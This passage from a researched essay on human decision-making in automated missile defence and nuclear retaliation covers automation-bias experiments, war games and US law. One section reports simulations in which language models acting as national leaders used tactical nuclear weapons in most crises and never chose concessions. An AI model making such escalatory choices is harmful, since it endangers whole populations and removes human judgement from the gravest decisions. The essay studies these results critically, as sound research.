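Where these conditions hold, the person who switches on the system can decide most of what matters about the shots that follow. All of them fail when a defender leaves a broad profile active for weeks in a sky full of friendly aircraft whose transponders don't always work. That was roughly the situation in Iraq, and someone had chosen it, though probably without expecting it to kill three allied airmen.

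### Interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome's planned space-based weapons might strike a missile at different stages of its flight. Michael's 90-second argument applies best to an object already above the atmosphere or nearing the end of its flight. An object on course for an American city and still higher than any aircraft flies is much like an Iron Dome target, though decoys are the main complication.

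The harder case is the boost phase, when a missile's engines are still burning. Interceptors for this phase have to orbit because ground-based ones are usually too far away. A long-range missile burns for roughly three to five minutes. If satellites need one minute to detect and track it and an interceptor needs two to reach it, a person has no time to decide if the missile burns for three minutes, and two minutes if it burns for five.

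More satellites could give the officer more time. If interceptors had to travel for only one minute, an officer facing a three-minute burn would have a minute to decide. But halving the travel time halves an interceptor's reach and so cuts the area it covers to about a quarter, so the defence would need roughly four times as many interceptors. The time available for a human decision at this stage therefore depends partly on how much a government is willing to spend.

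The safety conditions are also weaker during boost. Rocket engines burn whether they are carrying a warhead or a satellite, and countries attempted more than 250 orbital launches in 2024, some with astronauts aboard. No country has launched a nuclear missile attack, so the ratio of harmless launches to hostile ones is worse than the 4,000 to one that caused problems for Patriot. Planners could narrow the profile to launches from known missile fields, but that would miss submarines and mobile launchers and still include test flights. A rocket's destination also becomes clear only late in its burn, so the landing-point test that works well for Iron Dome can't be used at the start.

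Keeping the interceptors switched off outside a crisis would avoid most of these mistakes, but they would miss a surprise attack. It would also leave the arming decision to someone who knew about the crisis. That decision would be more serious than switching on a ship's gun, because destroying another country's rocket over its own territory could look like the start of a war. In the 1980s, decades before the Golden Dome proposal, Congress set a special rule on human decisions for boost-phase defences.

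Automatic interception would be much safer during the middle phase of a long-range missile's flight, but that phase lasts about 20 minutes, so an officer would usually have time to approve the shot.

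## Experiments on people who supervise automatic systems

An officer who has time to approve a shot may still approve the wrong one. Experimenters study this kind of mistake by putting people in charge of a simulated system, planting errors in it, and counting how many aren't caught. They can repeat the simulation with a different procedure to see whether people do better, which investigators can't do with a real shootdown.

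Two arrangements matter most here: consent, which puts a human in the loop, and veto, which puts a human on the loop.

### When the operator doesn't answer

Consent and veto differ most when the operator does nothing. As an invented example, suppose an operator fails to answer 20% of alarms in time and misjudges 10% of the rest. Under consent, a false alarm leads to a shot only if the operator answers and misjudges it, which happens in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of cases. Under veto, silence also leads to a shot, so it happens in 20% + 8% = 28% of cases. With the same error rates for real attacks, the system would fail to fire in 28% of cases under consent and 8% under veto.

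| Arrangement | Alarms the operator doesn't answer | False alarms that end in a shot | Real attacks that get no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 20% | 8% | 28% |
| Veto | 20% | 28% | 8% |
| Consent | 60% | 4% | 64% |
| Veto | 60% | 64% | 4% |

The operator is equally good at judging alarms in all four rows. When time is so short that most alarms go unanswered, the result depends mainly on the system's default, which someone chose long before the alarm. Veto suits interception, where a missed missile is usually the worse error, and consent suits retaliation.

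### Four drones and a 30-second veto

Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tested a veto on a simulated bombing mission. Their 12 participants were students, reserve officer trainees and serving military personnel. Each supervised four drones attacking air defences in two half-hour runs, one much busier than the other. Nine participants had to arm and fire every weapon themselves, with differing amounts of help in planning. For the other three, the computer armed and fired automatically unless the operator vetoed the action, using a box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand.

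During each run, headquarters cancelled two or three targets by text message, with an alert sound. The participants still destroyed eight cancelled targets, seven of them in the busy run. Each person had about three chances to make this mistake in the busy run, so participants made it roughly one time in five.

The comparison between arrangements is much less clear. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, wrote in their summary that the veto arrangement led to more strikes on friendly targets. But their statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.878), and the people who fired by hand with the least planning help also hit friendly targets relatively often. With three people in each group, the test could have detected only a very large difference.

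The veto group also scored best overall and best understood what was happening at the time. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that its members had become complacent, and advised against a veto arrangement where a wrong shot would have very serious consequences. The advice is sensible, but complacency about automatic firing can't explain the mistakes of people who had no automatic firing. Perhaps both groups were too busy to connect a message in one window with a weapon in another.

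Earlier experiments with up to four drones were also inconclusive. According to Cummings and Mitchell, people performed best under consent in one experiment, but a follow-up showed no difference.

Requiring a person's consent before automation acts can also fail. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because the instruction had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation was about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They missed conflicts most often when the automation did more than they expected.

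These were professionals using a familiar kind of aircraft, and nothing was supposed to happen without their agreement. In a dissertation on the same problem, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts, so even a supervisor who distrusts the machine has to know what it is about to do.

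### Mistakes of commission and omission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias, which used a basic flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), there were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The instruments were always right, and all the volunteers could see them.

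The students who had the computer missed about 41% of the problems it failed to report, whereas those who relied on the instruments alone missed about 3% of the same problems. Failing to act because the machine gave no prompt is called an error of omission. The students with the computer also made errors of commission, following its recommendation even when the instruments contradicted it.

A person with a veto over an automatic weapon is mainly there to prevent errors of commission, such as firing at an airliner that the computer has labelled a missile. Errors of omission matter when the computer fails to detect a real attack, or when it doesn't report that one of its own sensors has stopped working. The second of these happened on the Gettysburg, where the sailors did not know that their identification equipment had failed.

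Long quiet periods make people more likely to miss signals. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report when it jumped twice its usual distance. It did this about 12 times every half hour. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each later half hour.

Even when people are not bored, they miss more of what they are looking for if it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) that people looking for tools in simulated baggage images missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

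A reliable machine's errors are also hard for supervisors to catch, because they are rare. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore reduce the number of errors while making each one harder for the supervisor to catch. The number of uncaught errors can still fall, but a designer can't reliably estimate it by multiplying the machine's error rate by the supervisor's error rate from some other task.

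### Aircraft silhouettes in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, judging by the shape of its wings and tail. A supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then usually offered its own answer, which was randomly right or wrong. Participants could then change theirs.

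People with some background in AI relied on it more than people with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it into an index. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people at the bottom of the index switched answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for people at the top. People with more background nevertheless tended to express more trust in AI. They may have trusted the technology in general but been more selective about when to follow it.

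The fall in switching at the highest level of AI knowledge is less certain than the rise before it, because few participants reached that level; only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Switching is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, since a person who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well.

Participants switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This is consistent with people relying more on advice when they are hurried, but the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure. Olson and Sarter's study of pilots is better evidence on that effect.

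### West Point cadets and newer studies

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and AI background. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made little difference.

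This result is encouraging, but military training may not explain it. In the practice rounds, the public got 52% right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

They also reported the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a machine that is right. By their count, both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

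That figure is probably much too high. It is based on 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice, so the count seems to include rounds where the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported another recent experiment, in which the researchers found no automation bias. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from a human intelligence officer than when it came from an AI support system. The difference was greatest when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which may describe the same experiment, used a close replica of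 an AI system for military targeting.

But preferring human sources doesn't mean a person can catch errors. Someone might trust an intelligence officer more than a computer and still approve most of the computer's mistakes.

There is less evidence on experienced officers. Lushenko (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. These officers resemble the people who would advise a president much more than cadets do, but he measured their attitudes, not how often they caught a wrong recommendation.

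The newer studies confirm that some people follow wrong advice, and suggest that people with military training do so less often. They don't test the errors of omission that Skitka and colleagues found. The aircraft task used scripted answers labeled "AI." A current language model could give fluent reasons for a wrong identification, and might persuade people who would not follow a bare answer.

### Remedies

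*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) draws on case studies of accidents to recommend training, better design and better procedures. Experiments give mixed support for these remedies.

In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. This makes sense because people can learn to check a recommendation before following it, but nothing prompts them to check when the computer gives no alert.

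In the same experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the computer hadn't reported and to follow its wrong directives. Both crew members were looking at the same computer, so their errors probably had a common cause. The telephone calls between American command posts in 1980 worked better because officers at different posts saw different displays.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers made airline pilots answerable for their performance and found no significant improvement. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also remembered warning signs that had never appeared, which is a reason to treat operators' accounts of their decisions with caution.

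Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust in a machine, according to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues. The review found that the most effective designs encourage people to check the machine's output independently. Extra help can also distract people. In the drone experiment, one display highlighted future periods of heavy work and suggested ways to avoid them. Participants who had it did worst in the busy run because they kept rearranging the later schedule while urgent tasks waited.

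Forced delay has shown some promise outside the military. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to wait before seeing the advice, some had to decide for themselves first, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, though participants liked the most effective ones least. The main comparison grouped the three designs, so it doesn't show how much waiting alone helped.

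People choosing ingredients have time to pause for half a minute, and officers in a bunker after an attack may too. The same pause would use up a third of Michael's 90 seconds, and there is no time for it with Phalanx. Deciding before seeing the machine's answer is also impractical when the machine's classification appears on the screen first, as it did for the Patriot crews. Every participant in the aircraft experiments was able to decide before seeing the machine's answer, so the experiments may underestimate how often an operator of a real system would follow a wrong label.

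### From the laboratory to the warning centre

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course, and the best drone operator won $50. Real operators might concentrate harder because lives depend on them, or perform worse because they are frightened. Fear and confusion can be serious problems, as they were aboard the Vincennes, but no laboratory can ethically recreate them in full.

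The cadets also faced alarms far more often than NORAD did. A cadet judged ten aircraft in a session that typically took 12 minutes, while NORAD went months between threat assessment conferences. Nobody has run an experiment in which a participant works shifts for years before the one alarm that matters.

The rarity of real attacks might help people reject false alarms. In most automation-bias experiments the computer is usually right, so participants learn to believe it. Patriot crews in 2003 had a similar experience, since nine of their 11 engagements were against real missiles. Officers in a nuclear warning centre have the opposite experience, because every serious alarm they have ever heard of was false. Like Petrov, they may be quick to doubt the next alarm, even if it is real. The laboratory error rates therefore apply better to wartime air defence than to nuclear warning.

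The participants were also free to disagree with the computer. Under the instructions Strategic Air Command gave its duty officers in June 1980, an officer who could spot every planted error in these experiments might still have had to order the bomber crews to start their engines.

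## War games and surveys on automated retaliation

A government might want an automatic response so that its enemies believe it will strike. In the 1960s the American economist Thomas Schelling used the game of chicken to explain the problem of making such a threat believable. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. Each knows that the other would rather lose than die, so a threat to keep going straight is hard to believe. A driver can make the threat believable by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees this.

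Nuclear threats have the same weakness. Carrying one out against a nuclear-armed country invites a nuclear reply, so an opponent may expect the leader who made the threat to back down. The consequences don't deter a machine unless somebody programs it to take them into account.

This is a problem for the claim that people still choose what a reactive machine does. If automation makes a threat more believable by removing a later choice, it can't also preserve that choice. A government can't truthfully tell its citizens that a person will decide whether to retaliate and also tell its enemy that nobody will be able to stop the same strike. People still keep the earlier choice of whether to switch the machine on. The conflict is also milder if the machine acts only after the country's leaders are dead, since it then takes no choice from them, although it may take one from their successors.

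A more believable threat can increase the chance of a nuclear strike. As an invented example, suppose an opponent would gain 1 by crossing a red line and lose 10 in a nuclear strike, so crossing is worthwhile only if the chance of a strike is below 10%. If a leader would carry out the threat 5% of the time, the opponent crosses, and the chance of a strike is 5%. If a machine would carry it out 95% of the time, the opponent tries to stay back. But if the opponent still crosses one time in ten, by accident or because they misunderstand the threat, the chance of a strike is 0.1 × 0.95 = 9.5%. With the automatic threat, the opponent crosses far less often, but the chance of a nuclear strike nearly doubles, even before counting false alarms.

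Schelling also described threats that work through the risk of an accident. If two climbers are roped together, neither can believably threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. An automatic trigger creates a similar risk, because its sensors may be wrong.

### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable and more effective. They chose to test a threat made by an invader. This is a hard case because the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann had earlier found little evidence that nuclear threats help a country do more than defend itself.

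In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and Britain, a fellow NATO member, has promised to defend it. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and adds that Russia's radars and satellites could detect either. After answering questions about this vague warning, participants read a version in which Putin explicitly threatens that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack.

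In one version of the explicit threat, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, and "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the automatic system was on.

The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin controlled.

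| Study | Participants | Belief that Russia would strike if NATO crossed the line | Willingness to cross the line | Belief in an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, September 2023 | 800 members of the UK public | 12.3 points higher | Lower, with 20% strongly opposed against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| 2, February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the UK public | Higher | Lower, but not significantly | Higher |
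| 3, October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | 0.56 points higher, not significant | About 9 points lower | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

Making the threat explicit had a large effect by itself. In the first study, 35% of people thought a Russian strike was likely after the vague warning, and 56% did after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%.

Automation added to that effect, but only partly by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz estimated that belief in a strike accounted for a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to back down. Fear of an accident may account for some of the rest. That fear would help a government trying to frighten its opponent, but the government would face the same risk of an accident.

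The second study left out the sentence about who would make the final decision, since a real system might include an override. Participants still found the automated threat more believable, but its effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The omitted sentence was the clearest statement that Putin had given up the choice, so the result fits Schelling's argument. However, two studies with different participants can't prove that the wording made the difference.

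The responses from members of Parliament are the most relevant, because members are closest to the people who would make such a decision. On average, they put the chance of a Russian strike at nearly the same level under Putin's control (38.5%) and under automation (39.1%). They were nevertheless less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, by nine percentage points, or about ten of the 117 members. On the full seven-point scale, the difference was 0.18 points, with a p-value of about 0.04 in a one-sided test for an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, so the finding is fragile.

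Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations for this result. The members may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody can bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that pointing to an unprecedented danger would make it easier to justify to voters why they backed down. If the second explanation is right, automation worked by giving politicians an excuse to back down, and the commitment itself mattered less.

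### Who chooses when the threat is automatic

Schwartz and Horowitz concede that automated launch systems "do not completely eliminate human choice". People would have to design and activate the system, and might be able to override it. Activating the system in their scenario is a more informed choice than arming one in peacetime, because Putin would know which war he was in, which country he was threatening and what he wanted to prevent. But he wouldn't know which aircraft or sensor reading would set off the launch, or whether he would still want it by then.

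The threat leaves the last decision to NATO. British leaders could prevent the launch by staying out of Estonia, and defenders of reactive machines mean this kind of choice when they say that the attacker sets off the response. But here Russia is the invader. Whoever writes a trigger also decides what counts as an attack, and Russia's trigger counts the defence of Estonia as one.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call effects of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest" and discuss whether an enemy would believe a government's claim to have automated retaliation. Their experiments had set this problem aside, since participants learned from intelligence agencies that the system was on. A real government would be very unlikely to show an enemy its source code, and it would have a reason to lie, because a bluff brings the advantage of automation without the danger.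 They think the claim might still work if the enemy considered it reasonably possible, particularly if it came from an autocrat known to distrust his own army.

Bluffing is the only way for a leader to gain the credibility of automated retaliation and still keep the choice of whether to retaliate. The leader announces that retaliation is automatic but secretly keeps the ability to stop it. The bluff works only while the enemy believes the announcement, and an enemy who has thought about it will suspect that the leader has kept control. The survey results therefore probably overstate how much a real announcement would achieve, at least at first.

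These are the only experiments here that directly test an automatic nuclear trigger. They measure how people react to reading about one in a single invented crisis, at no risk to themselves. British opinion about a Russian threat may be a poor guide to how Indian leaders, for example, would react to a Pakistani one.

### Machines in a war over the Senkaku Islands

Unlike survey respondents, players in a war game have to deal with their opponents' next moves. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports on a game set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and American allies such as Japan all have large numbers of autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, has published an account of the moves.

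The game began with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack then cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect.

| Next moves | What the machines did | How the other side responded |
|---|---|---|
| Japan and the United States exercised around the Senkaku Islands | Missile defences on their warships ran fully autonomously | China watched |
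| China blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer | AI directed the blockade | The Americans saw no point in it, and it failed |
| China used submarines, AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port | The operation sank a cargo ship with no crew | Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces |
| China shot down anti-submarine aircraft | The aircraft were autonomous and had no crew | Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with people aboard |
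| China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets | Not specified | The fleets defended themselves, took losses and withdrew |

China declared victory, and the American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but two other causes appear at least as important in the published moves. The Americans couldn't tell what an AI-directed blockade was supposed to mean, and both unmanned losses seemed minor to the side that inflicted them, until the response killed a submarine's crew. The ships' automatic missile defences, the game's clearest example of a triggered response, provoked nothing. This mildly supports treating interception as a special case.

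Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This resembles Schelling's example of a driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, but it is a much weaker commitment because a crew can switch the setting back.

According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND's researchers thought escalation was less likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. China did roughly the reverse. But the more cautious side also lost the initiative, which commanders have reason to be reluctant to give up. A single game can't separate the effect of automation from the temperament of whoever played China.

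One contributor to the study developed the danger further in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). If one side reduced its attacks to open the way for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity might use the lull to advance. The game didn't test this argument. A weapon that only returns fire would not attack during the lull, but a single stray shot would set it off and end the lull, even if both governments wanted it to continue.

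### Experts who wrote a firing rule

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game in which 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, recommended rules for a new AI weapon before learning that it had gone wrong. Each team advised the US president in a fictional 2026 crisis in which small vessels of China's maritime militia faced an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams recommended when the weapon could fire, with options that included automatic fire, automated targeting only, and not using it. The experimenters randomly chose whether to tell each team that the weapon's accuracy was high or low, and that its crew was well or poorly trained.

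In the second half, every team learned that the president had used the weapon and that it had killed Chinese militia members. The teams then had to plan a response to a China that either escalated or wanted to keep things as they were.

Neither accuracy nor training had a statistically significant effect on the experts' choices, though the results leaned toward an effect of accuracy. If people do set the same rules for reliable and unreliable weapons, writing the rule is a much less informed choice than its defenders suppose. But with about five teams for each combination of accuracy and training, the game could easily have missed a real effect. It also can't show whether automatic fire made the killing more likely, because the weapon killed the militiamen whatever rule the team recommended.

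Lamparth and colleagues had two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simulate teams playing the same game. Both chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 also tended to choose fully automatic fire, whereas GPT-4 tended to limit the weapon to picking targets. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. This is a good reason not to replace human players with such simulations.

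In another set of games, by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, experts could exploit a weakness in an enemy's nuclear command computers, and many did. Schwartz and Horowitz report that in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with that ability launched a nuclear attack. An automatic trigger would add another computer that an enemy could attack, and it would give a nervous enemy another reason to attack early.

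### Language models in nuclear crises

The most widely reported game of 2026, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had language models instead of people act as leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 crises. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

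At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

Time pressure seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the effect of time can't be fully separated from the effect of the scenario. A deadline here also meant a final turn, after which the losing side could not recover, rather than a limit on the time to respond to an incoming missile.

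Two of the three all-out wars happened by accident. To represent faults and misunderstandings, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear action with a more extreme one and informed only the side that had made the move. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in another, and the program turned both into all-out war. These accidents are the part of the study closest to a triggered system, since the response went beyond what the decision-maker had chosen. But the program set the chance of an accident at 5% to 15% for each nuclear move, so the games can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail.

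Otherwise the study concerns AI that gives advice or makes decisions. The models reassessed the situation every turn. A fixed trigger does not, so it can't be persuaded to bluff or rushed by a deadline, but it also can't adjust when the other side is looking for a way out.

The game's rules may also explain much of the result. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to how much further it went, and a side with enough territory won. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries and let the models set their own aims. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the experimenters told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves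 instead of picking from a menu, so they don't know which difference between the two games mattered. An earlier study summarised by Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, had found some escalation in all five models it tested.

In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) objects to the conclusions the public and research funders have drawn from such work. The New York Post ran a headline calling the models "bloodthirsty" and more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Singer, who studies military technology, calls the headline accurate but thinks the scenario behind it is unrealistic, because no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to an AI. Payne agrees that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. No people played Payne's game, so the headline's comparison with humans had weaker support than Singer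 suggests.

Singer's political argument is persuasive about AI that would decide whether to start a nuclear war, but weaker about AI that would only retaliate when triggered. A leader who would never let a computer overrule him might still want one to act after his death, or to convince an enemy that he can't back down. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to act if its leaders were killed, although it kept officers in the bunker.

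Singer worries more about weapons that leave people less time to decide. He expects manoeuvring hypersonic missiles to cut that time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten, because they can get closer before radars detect them. He thinks governments should limit those weapons first. If they don't, the shorter decision time will strengthen the case that Lowther and McGiffin made in 2019 for leaving the response to a machine.

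## Laws and agreements that require a human decision

Legislators can require a person to start the response to a missile attack even when it has to begin within minutes, and accept that some missiles may get through as a result. The US Congress did this in 1987 for one kind of missile defence. Most later rules are vaguer about which decision a person must make, and some would let a government switch a system on and make no further decisions.

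### The 1984 hearing and the statute that followed

In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a programme to develop a shield against Soviet missiles. It included plans to hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines were still burning. In April 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, and Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's research agency, who would decide to fire. They said there would be so little time that a computer might have to decide. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running the film robot R2-D2 for president and asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision. Keyworth said he had not told him. When Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, Cooper replied that technology might make it impossible for the president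 to make one.

Cooper's reply assumed that engineers could write the right rule beforehand and know that it was right. Computer scientists argued about this the following year. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, said that no accepted principle of computer science showed the software to be impossible or impractical. David Parnas, a leading critic of the project, answered that he had never called it impossible. He had claimed that nobody could know with confidence that it met its specification, or that the specification was right.

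In December 1987, Congress passed Public Law 100-180. Section 224 forbids federal agencies to plan, fund or support missile defence command systems that would let a defence begin firing in the boost phase, or in the post-boost phase when a missile releases its warheads, "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". The full wording appears in the U.S. Code's *Weapons development and procurement schedules* (2010).

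Section 224 lets computers track missiles, choose among them and aim, as long as a person starts the firing. The test in the UN experts' paragraph 25 is almost the reverse, since it depends on who determined the target, regardless of who began the attack. Giving an officer only a veto would not satisfy section 224, because an officer who stays silent has made no affirmative decision.

But the section sets no time for the decision and no limit on how many shots it may cover. A general who switched on the interceptors in a crisis and let them fire at anything rising from certain missile fields could claim to have made an affirmative decision. This reading is possible but weak, because someone would have had to switch on even the system that alarmed the senators. Congress would have achieved very little if switching it on were enough.

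The difference could determine whether a boost-phase defence is practical, because an officer who must decide after the launch may have almost no time.

### Whether section 224 applies to Golden Dome

Section 224 was probably still in force at the end of 2024, though a later defence act could have changed it. The current U.S. Code, in a version that covers laws up to December 2024, no longer prints the section in full, and its editors' summary says the section "prohibited" such funding. The past tense probably doesn't mean the section was repealed, because the editors also use it for other provisions without reporting a repeal, and they expressly mark several neighbouring provisions as repealed but not this one. An editor's summary also can't repeal a law.

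The law's operative sentence covers any "strategic defense in the boost or post-boost phase" against ballistic missiles, and Golden Dome's boost-phase interceptors fit that description. The heading mentions the Strategic Defense Initiative, which no longer exists under that name. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that the restriction ended with the programme, but the operative sentence is not limited to it.

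Congress has since encouraged boost-phase missile defences. In 2017 it told the Missile Defense Agency to develop space-based interceptors that could work in the boost phase, if funding was available. In December 2024 it adopted a policy of defeating missiles "in all phases of flight", according to the U.S. Code's *National missile defense policy*. Neither provision conflicts with section 224, because the government can build a boost-phase defence that requires a human decision before it acts.

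Some supporters of Golden Dome want its command systems to make decisions without human input. Sherman (2025) reports in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* that Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense, argued that defence against hypersonic weapons and massed missiles requires such systems. Section 224 would forbid the Pentagon from even planning one for the boost phase, but would not apply to a system that fired only later in a missile's flight.

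Michael's example of a hypersonic missile 90 seconds away probably falls outside the section too, since such a weapon would normally have finished its boost long before. The law therefore requires a human decision during boost, when there may be no time for one, but not in the middle phase, when an officer might have 20 minutes. The rule makes more sense if it is based on the harm a mistake could do rather than on whether people have time to decide, because a mistaken shot during boost could destroy another country's rocket over its own territory.

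In 1985, members of a panel advising the Pentagon on SDI software argued that the proposed lasers couldn't penetrate the atmosphere, so a malfunctioning system could at worst hit a satellite or a launch that wasn't an attack. That would be far less harmful than a mistaken nuclear strike, though such a launch could be carrying astronauts.

### Clifford Johnson's case against launch on warning

Section 224 doesn't cover retaliation. Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, tried to get the courts to protect the human decision to retaliate. In February 1984 he sued the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, seeking a declaration that launch on warning was unconstitutional in peacetime. American cruise missiles had arrived in Britain a few months earlier, and Johnson regarded his home town as a target.

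He argued in his complaint that the time to respond was too short for competent judgement by the president or anyone acting for him, which made the procedure essentially autonomous whatever the manuals required, even if the radars weren't wired to the missiles. A computer error could then start a war, which would take away Congress's power to declare war and the president's command of the armed forces.

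A federal district court dismissed the case in July 1984 as unsuitable for a court to decide. The government had relied on the political question doctrine, under which judges leave a matter to Congress or the president when the Constitution assigns it to those branches or when judges have no workable standard for deciding it.

Johnson appealed, and three judges heard the arguments in San Francisco in July 1985. According to the transcript of the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), the government's lawyer, John Penrose, said the issue was whether the courts should consider the matter at all, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", an infamous 1857 ruling on slavery.

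One judge stated Johnson's theory more sharply than Johnson's lawyer had. If a computer decides whether to strike, the judge said, implementing the capability "is in itself a decision to engage in nuclear combat" should certain events occur. Defenders of reactive machines make a similar argument, that people decide when they write the rule and arm the system. In court, this argument worked against the government, because if arming an automatic response is the decision to fight, then someone makes that decision in peacetime, when there is time to ask Congress for a vote.

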